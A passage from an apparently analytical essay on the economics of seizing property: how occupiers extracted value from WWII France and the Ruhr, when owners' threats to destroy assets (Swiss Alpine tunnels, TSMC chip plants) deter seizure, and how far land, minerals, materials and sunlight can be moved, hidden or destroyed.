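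Scherner and White's figures for the German case, in *Paying for Hitler's War*, are broadly consistent with this. France and the Netherlands each delivered a third to a half of their industrial output to Germany, and by 1943 half the French workforce was working for the German war effort. Money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. Denmark delivered only about a tenth of its production, a difference Scherner and White attribute to politics rather than to the country's level of development.

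Hidden production in the Netherlands amounted to 20–25% of farm output. This reduced what the occupiers could seize, but Scherner and White judge that such diversion did not greatly impede them.

### How France paid

Germany left most French factories in place and took what they produced. France had to pay "occupation costs" far above what the occupation required, and Germany spent part of the money on French goods. When a French firm exported to Germany, the French authorities generally paid the firm in full by creating new francs, while Germany only recorded a debt in a clearing account. French savers and consumers bore the cost through inflation, rationing and public debt.

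This arrangement largely explains why owners did not wreck more. A French manufacturer who kept his factory open was paid and still owned the factory, so he would have lost a great deal by wrecking it. His workers also needed their wages. The peasant, by contrast, got more by killing his ox than by handing it over. An occupier who takes output but leaves the owners in place gives them a reason to protect the asset.

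Occhino, Oosterlinck and White's *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (2006) estimates the burden of France's payments to Germany using a growth model, which tracks how a country divides its income between consumption and investment over time. In the model, the payments were equivalent to a 16% cut in consumption for twenty years, or more than three years' worth of consumption without discounting. Germany's use of French workers and controls on wages and prices added to the burden. A later version of the paper, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), describes its estimates as lower bounds.

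These figures measure France's loss, which can exceed Germany's gain. A comparison with Germany's payments after the First World War is more useful for judging how much force can extract. Germany paid the Allies 83% of one year's gross domestic product between 1923 and 1931, according to The Wilson Quarterly's (2008) summary of the 2008 article. France paid Germany much more in about four years. Occhino and colleagues think the French payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact".

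### The Ruhr and other objections

The Ruhr is the case with the most organised popular resistance. French and Belgian troops occupied this German coal and steel region in January 1923 to enforce reparations. The German government told miners, railway workers and officials not to cooperate, and paid them to stay at home. Coal deliveries collapsed. But Germany printed the money for these payments, which fed a hyperinflation that destroyed its currency. The government gave up the campaign in September, and that autumn the mine owners agreed to resume deliveries.

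The historian Sally Marks estimated that the occupation netted nearly 900 million gold marks, so it seems to have been profitable even though the first months went badly. Withholding work hurt the Germans more than the occupiers, and it could last only as long as someone could feed the strikers. The occupiers were also much less brutal than Nazi Germany. Resistance on this scale would probably have been harder to sustain against an occupier willing to shoot strikers or let them starve.

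Liberman's conclusion concerns what an occupier can extract once he is in control, and largely leaves out what he must spend to get there. Germany's receipts from France look small compared with the cost of a war that it lost. That cost belongs in K in the net-take formula.

The German case was also short. An occupier can run down machines, postpone maintenance and underfeed people for four years, but not for forty without reducing what there is to take. The Soviet empire lasted more than four decades, but extraction did not continue at its early rate. Moscow stripped factories and took reparations from parts of eastern Europe in the first years. By the 1970s it was selling its allies oil below world prices, and so may have been paying to keep its empire.

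The political scientist Stephen Brooks accepts that conquest could be profitable in the past, but argues in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) that changes in how firms organise production across borders have significantly lowered its benefits in the most economically advanced countries. A steel mill in 1940 needed coal, ore and workers who lived nearby. A modern electronics plant may depend on foreign parts and software, and on a few hundred engineers who could find work elsewhere. Someone who seizes the building gains little if the suppliers stop delivering and the engineers leave.

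This is usually called the argument from knowledge-based economies. It implies that V, the booty value, is lower even before owners have hidden or destroyed anything. It seems right within limits, though no army has since occupied one of the most advanced economies long enough to test it. Some engineers would also stay, for the same reasons French workers did. The argument covers only the most advanced countries, and even there it applies much less to mines, fields and dams.

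### Locked farm machines in Ukraine

Two cases from Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 concern assets that the seizer captured undamaged but could not use.

In the first weeks of the war, Russian soldiers took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied city of Melitopol. CNN reported in May 2022 that some of the tractors and combine harvesters had ended up in Chechnya, more than a thousand kilometres away. The dealer could track them by satellite, and someone had locked them remotely, so the people who now had them could not start them.

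A contact of the dealer told CNN that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that they could make money from spare parts even if the lock held. If a harvester is worth 100 in working order and 30 in parts, locking it gives a d of 0.7, but d falls to almost zero if the lock fails.

An owner can undo a software lock if he gets the machine back, so he gives up less by using one than he would by slaughter or demolition. But only whoever controls the software can lock the machine, and that may be the manufacturer or a dealer rather than the farmer who bought it.

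### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, on 3–4 March 2022. Its six reactors, which have a combined capacity of about 6,000 megawatts, were largely intact. But the plant has generated no electricity since 11 September 2022, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zaporizhia NPP temporarily lost external power, grid connection restored* (2026).

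The plant no longer supplies power, but it needs a constant supply to cool its nuclear fuel. On 25 November 2026 it lost its only working external power line and had to switch to diesel generators, for the 28th time since the war began. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that all six reactors were in cold shutdown. Staff had turned off the site's heating to save fuel, and the remaining fuel could run two generators for more than ten days. On 1 December the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, proposed a local ceasefire from 5 December to repair the line. Ukraine had not yet replied, according to *Russia proposes local ceasefire from Dec 5 to repair power line* (2026).

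Russia intends to use the plant. The Russian regulator has licensed three of the six reactors, most recently unit 6 in October 2026, and The Insider reports that Rosatom has approved a plan to restart generation. But Rosatom's head says the restart can begin only once the military risks are gone, and has given no date. The plant's larger power line has been out of use since March. Rosatom's head said in September that Russia had finished repairing the line but that it had to be energised from territory Ukraine controls. In November the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, was still seeking an agreement on repairs.

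By early December 2026 the plant had been idle for about four and a quarter years. At a 5% discount rate, the delay would have cost 19% of the plant's value if it restarted at once and could run forever. But the reactors date from 1985 to 1996 and will wear out. If they had twenty years of operation left in 2022 and the shutdown does not extend their lives, the cost is about 30%, by the same formula used for a seizer who holds a mine for only twenty years.

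Ukraine did not need to wreck the reactors to cause this loss. A nuclear plant at the front is too dangerous to run, and it needs connections that the seizer does not fully control. T is then the length of the conflict, which an engineer cannot estimate by inspecting the reactors. The plant may still have been worth taking for Russia, since Ukraine lost the electricity too. But that is a gain only if the seizer wants to hurt the owner, and a seizer who wanted only electricity would have had nothing but expenses so far.

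### How estimates go wrong

The most serious mistake is to treat a short war as evidence about a permanent seizure. At Maikop, d was almost 1, meaning the owners denied the invader nearly all the oilfield's value, but he stayed for less than six months. If he had stayed for thirty years and needed three to repair the field, he would have lost 18% of its value to the delay at a 5% discount rate.

Historical cases are therefore more useful for estimating T and the cost of repairs than for supplying d directly. An assessor can then combine these estimates with the seizer's discount rate and holding time, but should also adjust T for the conditions in which the repairs took place. Partisans and poor roads slowed the work at Maikop, and a seizer who had won outright could probably have done it faster.

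Repeated small interruptions can reduce a patient seizer's returns far more than a single act of destruction. The delay formula covers damage that happens once, when a permanent seizer can wait for repairs. If somebody stops a mine for three months every year, the seizer loses 25% of its output every year, however low his discount rate. He has to stop the attacks, which raises K, or accept the loss. By comparison, his loss from the three-year flood was 2.9% at a discount rate of 1%.

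An assessor should also check whether repairs would restore the full yield. Repairing a well doesn't bring back oil that has burned or that the owner sold before the seizure. In Kuwait, the official who expected a five-year recovery also feared that water and sand would damage the underground reservoir and raise production costs by 400%. Such damage would have permanently lowered the fields' value.

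## When a threat to destroy deters a seizure

The Soviet peasants who killed their cattle left the state with less, but most of them would rather have kept the cattle. An owner does much better if the seizer foresees the destruction and leaves the property alone than if the threat fails and the owner has to carry it out.

### How much the threat must put at risk

With the numbers from the opening example (V = 100, K = 20, R = 30), owners of fully captive property have to destroy more than half of it to make seizure unprofitable. In general, seizure stops paying when the destroyed share d is large enough that:

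d > 1 − (K + R)/V

The seizer can't be sure beforehand that the owners will carry out their threat. If he puts the chance at p, and they would destroy a share D, he expects to lose pD on average, so the threat deters him only if pD exceeds 0.5. A threat to destroy everything deters him if he thinks the owners are more likely than not to do it. If they threaten to destroy 60%, he has to be at least 83% sure. A threat to destroy 40% won't stop him even if he is certain of it. The think tank Defense Priorities likewise writes that a deterrent depends on its severity and its credibility. A seizer who dislikes gambles would be deterred at lower probabilities than these.

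Damage that the seizer can repair may not deter him. In the earlier example, the three-year flood cost a permanent seizer about 34% of the mine's value, including repairs, so he would still take the mine and pump it out.

The owners can deter seizure with a smaller threat if they make peace worth more to the seizer. If he collects 50 from them instead of 30, they need to put only 30% of the property at risk, but they pay for this every year through higher taxes or worse terms of trade.

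The owners must threaten to destroy a larger share of the property if the seizer also wants something else, such as prestige or the end of a rival. If he values that at W, the share must exceed (V + W − K − R)/V. When W is 20, this threshold is 70%. When W is 50 or more, even a threat to destroy all the property gives him no reason to stay away.

### Whether the owner would carry it out

A condition that is harder to meet is that the owner must still want to destroy the asset once the soldiers arrive. He gains by destroying it only if its salvage value, plus the value he places on the seizer's loss, minus any punishment, exceeds what he could expect to keep by submitting.

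The peasant with the ox passes this test easily, because he gets more by killing it than by handing it over.

A householder might threaten to burn down his house if anyone seizes it. The ashes would be worth nothing to him. If he submits, there is an even chance that the seizer will let him stay as a tenant, which he values at 50, so submitting is worth 25 to him on average.

| | Seizer gets | Owner gets |
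|---|---|---|
| Seizer leaves the house alone | 30 | 70 |
| Seizer takes it, owner submits | 80 | 25 |
| Seizer takes it, owner burns it | −20 | 0 |

The seizer would rather leave the house alone than end up with ashes, so the threat would deter him if he believed it. But he can see that the owner prefers 25 to nothing, so he expects the owner to submit and takes the house.

The seizer can make such threats less believable by treating owners better if they submit. He may give up little by promising a householder a secure tenancy, and the householder then has more to lose by destroying the house. Cruelty makes the threats more believable, because an owner who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to spare the house.

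The seizer also has to believe that the house will survive if he holds back. If he thinks the owner will burn it regardless, he gains nothing by leaving it alone. So the owner also has to make a believable promise to spare the house, which owners who are already wrecking their property in a panic can't do.

### Binding the owner in advance

The economist Thomas Schelling described ways around this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). His central idea is that a person can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. If a machine will burn the house as soon as anyone breaks in, the threat is credible even if the householder would rather become a tenant than lose the house. The machine can deter only a seizer who knows about it.

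An owner can also hand the decision to someone with different interests, such as a guard with strict orders who does not live in the house. The owner can stake his reputation on the threat, so that he would lose more by backing down than the 25 he would save. Or he can leave the outcome partly to chance, since people may well believe that a fight in a wooden house could start a fire, even if few would believe that he would set one himself.

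All of these are dangerous for the owner. If the machine has a 1% chance of going off by accident each year, it has a 26% chance of doing so within thirty years. The householder loses the 70 he enjoys if there is an accident, and 45 if there is a seizure. The machine therefore has to cut the yearly chance of seizure by about 1.6 percentage points just to offset the risk of accidents, and by more if some seizers will come anyway.

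Preparations can also prompt an earlier attack. A seizer who hears that the householder has ordered such a machine has a reason to come before it arrives, or to come by surprise and disable it.

The seizer can weaken the threat by promising to shoot anyone who starts a fire, but this works only while the owner can still choose whether to start one. Because the promise has no effect once the owner has given up that choice, the seizer does better to punish any preparations for a fire. He can also give up his own choice, for example by publicly ordering his troops to advance whatever happens. If both sides have done this, the house burns and neither gets what it wanted.

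### The Swiss rail tunnels

Switzerland prepared a threat of this kind in the Second World War. The Gotthard and Simplon tunnels carried trains through the Alps between Germany and Italy. According to *The Swiss "War"*, a 1945 newspaper account, the Axis wanted the tunnels because the Brenner route through Austria was overstrained and exposed to air attack, and the route through France was long.

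In July 1940 the Swiss commander, General Henri Guisan, announced that the defence would concentrate on the Alps. Light forces near the frontier would fight to the last, while most of the army withdrew to a mountain redoubt around the two tunnels. The army planned to blow up the tunnels if Germany invaded.

This threat was more believable than the householder's. If Germany had controlled the lowlands, trains through the tunnels would mostly have served Germany, so the Swiss would have lost little by destroying them. The decision also lay with soldiers inside the redoubt. But many of those soldiers had families in the lowlands, whom Germany could have punished.

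Historians disagree on how much the threat mattered. The Swiss Federal Archives' *Memories of active service and réduit* notes that experts differ over whether and when Germany meant to attack, and over why it never did, although early German plans certainly existed. Swissinfo reports the historian Schäfer's view that the ceasefire with France saved Switzerland. Hitler apparently ordered the invasion plans days before the ceasefire of 22 June 1940, and German forces would have crossed Switzerland to reach southern France if the fighting had continued. The redoubt can't explain why Germany did not invade that June, because Guisan announced it a month later.

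Its contribution after that is harder to judge, because Switzerland was also useful to Germany as an independent country. It sold Germany arms and machinery, gave it credit, and supplied Swiss francs in return for gold, much of which Germany had looted. Coal for Italy went through the tunnels. Schäfer doubts that supplying hard currency protected the Swiss, and points to how serious the military threat was. But the plans of 1940 prove only that Germany considered an attack despite the trade, which may still have influenced later decisions.

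In the formula, these services raise R, which lowers the amount the Swiss had to put at risk. Suppose an intact Switzerland was worth 100 to Germany, would cost 30 to conquer and hold, and yielded 60 if left alone. Germany would then gain 10 more by invading than by leaving it alone, and a believable threat to more than a tenth of the value would be enough to prevent an invasion. With these made-up numbers, the threat to the tunnels is decisive, but only because trade had already reduced the gain from invading from 70 to 10. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the Swiss case is weak evidence that such a threat can succeed without a profitable peace.

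The tunnels also provide an example of pre-emption, but this time the German army planned the destruction. In 1945, as it retreated, it prepared to blow up the Simplon tunnel. According to the Swiss National Museum's *Wehrmacht planned to dynamite Simplon Tunnel* (2020), Peter Bammatter contacted the Italian resistance, and partisans who had learned of the plan attacked Varzo, near the tunnel's Italian end, on 22 April, and the tunnel survived.

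### Taiwan's chip plants

The best-known modern proposal concerns the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading maker of advanced computer chips. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) argued that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. They therefore proposed that Taiwan make victory unattractive by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded.

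They noted that Chinese factories had made only 6% of the semiconductors China used in 2020. Losing TSMC would cripple China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war, and the damage would last for years. China already buys TSMC's chips, and that trade is part of R, so if an invasion left the plants in ruins, China would lose the trade as well as fail to gain the plants.

McKinney and Harris see credibility as the main difficulty, and their remedies resemble Schelling's. An automatic mechanism could destroy the plants once an invasion was confirmed. Taiwan's leaders could declare in advance that they would never let an adversary capture the industry, and the United States could plan to evacuate the engineers. They cite Sweden as a precedent, because it threatened to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded. But Sweden was also selling Germany the ore, so it raises the same doubt as the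 Swiss case.

Later accounts are often unclear about who was supposed to destroy what. Fortune's *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (2026) describes the article as advocating the bombing of the plants, whereas McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, describes it as a proposal that Taiwan threaten to "self-destruct" its own machinery. The difference affects the threat's credibility, because an outsider does not have to live with the loss. Elbridge Colby, an American defence strategist, has argued that the destruction should not be left to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*. In Schelling's terms, that gives the decision to an agent who would find the threat easier to carry out. It would still be expensive for the United States. When Congressman Seth Moulton raised the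 idea of blowing up TSMC in 2023, the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy replied that it would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. Moulton had also said that he was not advocating it, but the clip that spread in China omitted this, according to FTV News' *Congressman's 'bomb TSMC' remarks taken out of context* (2023).

Taiwan's government rejected the idea. Taiwan News reported that the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, responded to Moulton by saying that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any facility in Taiwan. A seizer who hears this will lower his estimate of p, whatever Taiwan's leaders might do in a real invasion. *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, a reply to McKinney and Harris in The National Interest, adds that Taiwan's own forces would need the chips for their missiles.

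China has an incentive to encourage this reluctance. In August 2026 the Taiwanese outlet i-Media reported that a Beijing account on Taiwan affairs had argued in a post that TSMC should keep its managerial autonomy after unification and gain fuller access to the mainland market. The post is not a government guarantee, but such an offer works like the secure tenancy, because managers and engineers gain less by wrecking the plants when they expect to keep more.

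Another objection is that chips are not China's main reason for wanting Taiwan. Its leaders have nationalist reasons, and their legitimacy at home is involved, so W may be very large. McKinney and Harris accept that China might invade whatever the consequences, but they answer that its leaders also care about growth and stability at home and have held back before. They combine the threat to destroy the plants with sanctions, guerrilla resistance and the prospect of nuclear-armed neighbours, which make conquest less attractive. They also want Washington to restate that it has no plans to support independence, which makes restraint easier for Beijing. They concede that none of these punishments would be enough by itself. That seems right, and it makes destroying the plants a fairly small part of the case for deterrence.

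### Plants that would stop anyway

Chen Ming-tong, Taiwan's security chief in 2022, thought destroying the plants was unnecessary. Bloomberg's *No need to blow up TSMC in China war* quotes him as saying that China might get hold of the golden hen but "it won't be able to lay golden eggs". He told legislators that TSMC could not continue production without equipment and components from all over the world.

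In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) build on Brooks's argument about production across borders. Chip-making depends on design software from the United States, South Korea and Europe, lithography machines from the Netherlands and Japan, and specialty chemicals from Japan. Pham and Scholten argue that China would have more reason to invade if TSMC could make advanced chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, because China could then take the plants and run them.

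If losing supplies cuts the plants' value to the seizer from 100 to 30, he already gets less than the 50 he needs, and a threat to blow up the plants adds no further deterrence. The suppliers would also find it easier to carry out their threat to stop deliveries than Taiwan would to destroy the plants, because the suppliers destroy nothing and can resume deliveries later.

That last advantage is also a weakness, because countries short of advanced chips would have a strong interest in getting the plants running again, whoever held them. A patient seizer might expect the embargo to break down, and he could develop substitutes while he waited.

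Most attention has gone to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on chips. *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a report carried by the Bangkok Post in May 2024, cited unnamed sources who said that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely, and that the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML and TSMC declined to comment. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had already said that an invasion would leave the factories "non-operable".

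Newer reports support part of this. In 2026 American officials suspected that an EUV machine had reached China, which ASML denied. Jacobs's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* describes a company document in which ASML claims it can automatically detect any interruption or loss of connection across the 314 machines in use. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that ASML says it knows the location of every machine it has made. But detecting that a machine has stopped does not show that ASML can stop it remotely, so the evidence for the remote shut-off still comes mainly from the anonymous sources of 2024.

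If the shut-off works, it avoids much of the credibility problem, because ASML has already sold the machines, would not be under the occupier's control, and could presumably switch them on again if the invasion failed. But like the dealer's lock on the Ukrainian tractors, the shut-off leaves the decision to someone other than the owner. TSMC has to trust ASML and the Dutch government to use it only when TSMC would want them to.

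### When the property has many owners

A threat to destroy property is much harder to organise among thousands of owners than within a single organisation, such as TSMC or the army that guarded the Swiss tunnels. Each owner bears the whole loss of destroying his own share, while deterrence protects all of them.

Suppose a thousand householders each face the choice in the table, and the seizer will stay away only if more than half of them have bound themselves to burn their houses. One householder's decision makes a difference only if exactly 500 of the other 999 have done so. Even if each of the others is as likely to bind himself as not, the chance of that is about 2.5%. Being left alone is worth 45 more to him than being seized, so binding himself gains him about 1.1 on average. But there is an even chance that too few of the others join. The seizer then comes, the householder's house burns,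 and he loses the 25 he could have expected as a possible tenant. Since this happens half the time, his average loss is 12.5, which is more than he gains. He and his neighbours will therefore not bind themselves, although all of them would be better off if they all did.

The peasants with oxen had no such difficulty, since each gained by slaughtering his animals regardless of what his neighbours did. But they could not use the threat of slaughter to bargain, because no one could promise the state that millions of households would spare their animals if it left them alone.

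A government or an owners' association can sometimes solve this by making the commitment for everyone, or by agreeing to compensate those who lose their property. The compensation has to come from something the seizer can't take, so owners without wealth abroad may have nothing to pay it with. The seizer can also divide the owners. If 600 of the thousand householders have merely pledged to burn their houses, he needs to win over just 100 of them, which he can do by offering secure tenancies to the first 100 who open their doors.

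## Whether land, energy and matter can be moved, hidden or destroyed

Owners can threaten to destroy only what they are able to destroy, and some of the most valuable things people own are very hard to get rid of. The table applies the tests from the earlier sections to each main kind of holding.

| Holding | Can owners move it? | Can they hide it? | Can they destroy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | No | No, surveyors and satellites have mapped it | Only by flooding or contaminating it, which also harms whoever lives there |
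| Buildings | Rarely | No | Yes, but the site and the rubble remain |
| Mineral and fuel deposits | Only by extracting them first | Only if nobody else has found them | Mostly no, though damage to wells and shafts delays extraction |
| Power plants | Some of the equipment, given months | No | Yes, but the site usually remains usable |
| Sunlight falling on an area | No | No | No, though owners can wreck the panels |
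| Refined materials | Yes, if small for their value | Yes, if small for their value | Fuels by burning, metals only by scattering |
| Financial claims on any of these | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, but the asset itself remains |

The assets above the last two rows are almost entirely captive, though machinery is a partial exception. The Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 large factories east in the second half of 1941, ahead of the German army, but left the buildings, mines and dams behind.

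### Land and buildings

Land and buildings make up most of the world's physical wealth. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that the world's real assets, which include property, infrastructure, machinery and intellectual property, were worth $620 trillion in 2025. Household wealth was $570 trillion, about half of it in real estate, and households owned two thirds of all real estate. Real estate was therefore worth about $430 trillion, or roughly 70% of real assets.

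*How much is global real estate worth?* (Tostevin and Rushton, 2025) gives a somewhat lower total of $393.3 trillion for the end of 2024. EdgeProp (2025) reports that homes account for $286.9 trillion of this, and that all the gold ever mined is worth $20.2 trillion. So gold, the asset that owners have hidden most successfully, is worth about a twentieth as much as real estate.

These totals combine land with the buildings on it, but fire destroys only the buildings. Suppose a house and its plot are worth 100 together, 60 for the building and 40 for the plot. If the owner burns the house down, the seizer still gets a plot worth 40, less the cost of clearing it. In a city centre where the plot accounts for 70, fire can destroy at most 30. Owners in the earlier example had to put more than half of the property at risk to deter the seizer, so owners in the city centre could not deter him even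 if he was certain they would burn everything.

Flooding usually only delays the use of land. In April 1945 German troops blew up the dyke of the Wieringermeer, a Dutch polder of about 20,000 hectares. Engineers had drained it by December, and farmers grew crops again the next year. By the delay formula, losing a year's use costs a permanent holder less than 5% of the land's value at a 5% discount rate, though he would also have to pay to repair the dyke and rebuild the farms.

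Contamination can last much longer. The accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986 emptied a zone of about 2,600 square kilometres in Ukraine, and farmers still could not use most of it forty years later. For a seizer who wants to farm, a forty-year delay reduces the land's value by 86% at a 5% discount rate and by 33% at 1%. Other uses do not need clean soil, and in 2018 a small solar plant opened close to the ruined reactor. Contamination therefore does the most harm to people who have to eat and drink there, usually the owners, while a seizer who wanted only a site for machines might lose little.

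### Scattered matter

Apart from nuclear reactions, which change one element into another, the only way to destroy a material such as copper is to mix it with something else or spread it out. The copper still exists, so the seizer loses the energy and time he needs to collect it again.

Gold in seawater is an extreme case of dilution. In the 1920s the German chemist Fritz Haber hoped to pay his country's war reparations with it, but he gave up when he found that the sea held far less gold than earlier estimates suggested. Later measurements in the Atlantic and north Pacific found about one gram in every 100 million tonnes of water, which is about 40,000 Olympic swimming pools' worth.

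Raising that much water by one metre takes about 270,000 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost $27,000. A gram of gold is worth about $129 at $4,000 an ounce, so the pumping would cost roughly two hundred times as much as the gold it recovered.

Physics sets a much lower limit. Separating a dilute substance from a mixture takes at least RT ln(1/x) of work per mole, where R here is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and x is the fraction of the mixture's molecules that belong to the substance. For gold in seawater, x is about 10⁻¹⁵, which gives 0.4 kilojoules per gram. The pumping uses about two billion times as much. Most of the energy therefore goes into handling the water, and a seizer with a better method, such as a filter that sits in an ocean current, might avoid much of that. An assessor should not assume that matter that is uneconomic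 to recover today will remain so.

Owners can rarely scatter materials so thoroughly that they are not worth recovering. A wrecked airliner is still mostly aluminium, and remelting scrap aluminium takes only about 5% of the energy needed to make it from ore. Many copper mines work ore that is less than 1% copper, so rubble containing 1% copper would be at least as rich. Demolition destroys the work that went into a machine or building, which may be most of its value, but a seizer who wants the materials loses much less.

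Fuel is different because its value lies in its chemical energy, not its atoms. When oil burns, its carbon and hydrogen survive as carbon dioxide and water, but turning them back into oil would take at least as much energy as the fire released. Owners can therefore destroy all the value of a tank of oil by burning it, but they can't easily burn oil that is still underground, where there is no air.

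### Sunlight

An owner cannot carry off sunlight or use it up in advance, so whoever seizes a field gets all the sunlight that falls on it from then on. The owner can destroy his solar panels, but the seizer then loses only the cost of replacing them and the electricity they would have produced in the meantime.

A short calculation gives Earth's share of the Sun's output. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's orbit, it has spread over a sphere of radius d, the distance from the Sun. Earth blocks a disc of radius r. The share it receives is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

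πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

Earth has a radius (r) of 6,371 kilometres and orbits at an average distance (d) of 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth receives roughly 174,000 terawatts before clouds and ice reflect part of it. People use about 20 terawatts from all energy sources.

The seizer's gain depends on how much energy he can already collect elsewhere. If he runs on 20 terawatts and cannot build in space, Earth's sunlight could increase his supply almost nine-thousandfold. If he already collects a millionth of the Sun's output, all the sunlight that reaches Earth would add only 0.045%. If he could collect all the rest of the Sun's output, Earth's sunlight would add one part in 2.2 billion.

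The owners' leverage shrinks in the same proportion. A seizer who could draw on the whole Sun would lose very little even if the owners could somehow deny him all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Any leverage that Earth's sunlight gives them is therefore greatest before the seizer can build large collectors in space.

Seizure can still be profitable when the property is a tiny share of what the seizer already has, because the net-take formula compares the property's value with K and R. The 174,000 terawatts at stake is still an enormous amount of power. The seizer could leave it alone without losing much, but he might also be able to take it with very little effort.

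### Extraction before seizure

Owners of a fixed resource can escape seizure only indirectly, by turning the resource into something movable before the seizer arrives. An oil company, for example, can pump its oil, sell it and keep the money in another country. Iceland does something similar, though for ordinary commercial reasons, when it uses electricity from its rivers and geothermal heat to smelt aluminium for export.

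Ngo Van Long's *Resource Extraction under the Uncertainty about Possible Nationalization* (1975) models how a firm should respond when the state may take its resource deposit at some unknown date.

Suppose a barrel of oil sells for 100 today and money earns 4% interest. An owner who is sure of his property will keep the barrel in the ground only if he expects it to fetch at least 104 next year. If there is a 10% chance that the state takes the deposit first, he has only a 90% chance of getting next year's price, so that price must be at least about 116 (104 divided by 0.9) to make waiting worthwhile. The risk works like a higher interest rate, and Long shows that it leads owners to extract faster at first and exhaust the deposit sooner, unless the state takes it before they finish.

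The risk of seizure can make owners extract their oil much faster. In a simple version of the model, extraction costs nothing and customers buy 2% more oil whenever the price falls by 1%. Owners then deplete the remaining oil at a yearly rate of 2 × (interest rate + risk of seizure). With an interest rate of 4% and a 10% yearly risk of seizure, that rate is 28%, compared with 8% without the risk. After five years without a seizure, owners who face the risk have 25% of their oil left, compared with 67% for owners who don't.

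Extracting and selling the oil protects the owners only if they can keep the money somewhere the seizer can't reach. If he can reach their bank accounts, the sale makes their wealth easier to take, since money is easier to move than oil. This version of the model also assumes that extraction costs nothing, but a new oilfield needs wells, pumps and pipelines before it yields anything.

Suppose a well costs 60 to drill and then earns 20 a year for five years. At 4% interest those earnings are worth 89 today, so the owner drills. If he faces a 10% chance of seizure each year, they are worth 66, and he still drills. At 20% they are worth only 49, so he leaves the oil in the ground. The threat of seizure can therefore stop an owner from drilling a new well, even though it makes him pump an existing one faster.

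Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, tested which effect is stronger. The probability of confiscation can't be observed, so they inferred it from politics. They used 3,225 country-year observations to estimate how a country's investment depends on its type of government and on events such as revolutions, controlling for income, schooling and trade. Parliamentary democracies invested 8.5 percentage points more of their output than monarchies. Each extra percentage point in the yearly frequency of revolutions was associated with 0.14 points less investment.

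Bohn and Deacon combined these estimates into an index of ownership security and compared it with records of oil and forests. The table shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more security, which is a typical gap between a country and the average.

| Resource | Observations | Difference where ownership was more secure |
|---|---|---|
| Oil wells drilled per year | 643 | 46% more |
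| Oil production relative to known reserves | 687 | 25% more |
| Change in forest cover, 1980–85 | 71 | 2.3 percentage points higher |

Deforestation followed the pattern Long's model predicts. Countries with insecure ownership lost more forest, and the difference was about half the average change in forest cover over those five years. Clearing a forest takes mostly labour, so an owner who fears losing one can cut it down quickly. Oil companies did the opposite where ownership was insecure, drilling fewer wells and extracting known reserves more slowly. Bohn and Deacon explain that the risk discouraged investment in equipment. The journal version, *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Deacon and Bohn, 2000), also concludes that ownership risk slows resource use in some circumstances.

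The oil results come mostly from comparing secure countries with insecure ones, which may differ in other ways too. When Bohn and Deacon allowed for fixed differences between countries, the index no longer had a significant effect on drilling or production. The forest result is less solid than it looks in the table, because a method that gives less weight to extreme cases halved the estimate and left it statistically insignificant.

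Bohn and Deacon also looked at how production changed within each of 25 countries as ownership became more or less secure. They found a significant relationship in only seven. In four of these, production slowed when ownership became less secure, but in Iran, Iraq and Oman it sped up. Ownership in those three was especially insecure and changeable, and Bohn and Deacon suggest that short-run considerations dominated.

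Later evidence from the same region supports Long. Merrill and Orlando (2020), in *Oil at risk*, studied the monthly output of nine state oil monopolies in the Middle East and North Africa from 1996 to 2014. Each additional violent attack in a country was associated with 0.24–0.27% higher oil production six to fifteen months later. Attacks on the government had a larger effect than attacks in general, which fits the idea that rulers who might lose power want to sell the oil while they can.

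However, more than four fifths of the attacks took place in Iraq, where other factors also affected production after the 2003 invasion. Merrill and Orlando got similar results when they controlled for the war there, but evidence drawn so heavily from one country is hard to generalise. These producers also already had wells and pipelines, so they could respond without first building an oilfield.

The number of owners may also matter. *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources* models firms that draw on a shared stock when nobody knows in advance which of them expropriation will exclude. A firm that might keep its access while its rivals lose theirs has some reason to leave more of the stock for later.

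An assessor should mainly consider how much more an owner must invest before he has a product to sell. The assessor should expect owners under threat to sell timber, stored metal and oil from working wells, which raises f. An undeveloped deposit is more likely to stay in the ground until the seizer arrives, perhaps with more left in it than if the owners had felt safe.

An owner has even fewer ways to keep land and sunlight from being seized. He can cut the trees on his land or exhaust its soil, but he can't collect the next decade's sunlight or rent this year. He can sell the land, but the buyer will pay less because he takes on the risk of seizure. A field that earns 4 a year is worth 100 at 4% interest if ownership is secure. A 10% yearly risk of seizure reduces its value to about 29 (4 divided by 0.14), so the owner loses about 71 even if he sells before anything is seized.

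### Deeds, shares and registries

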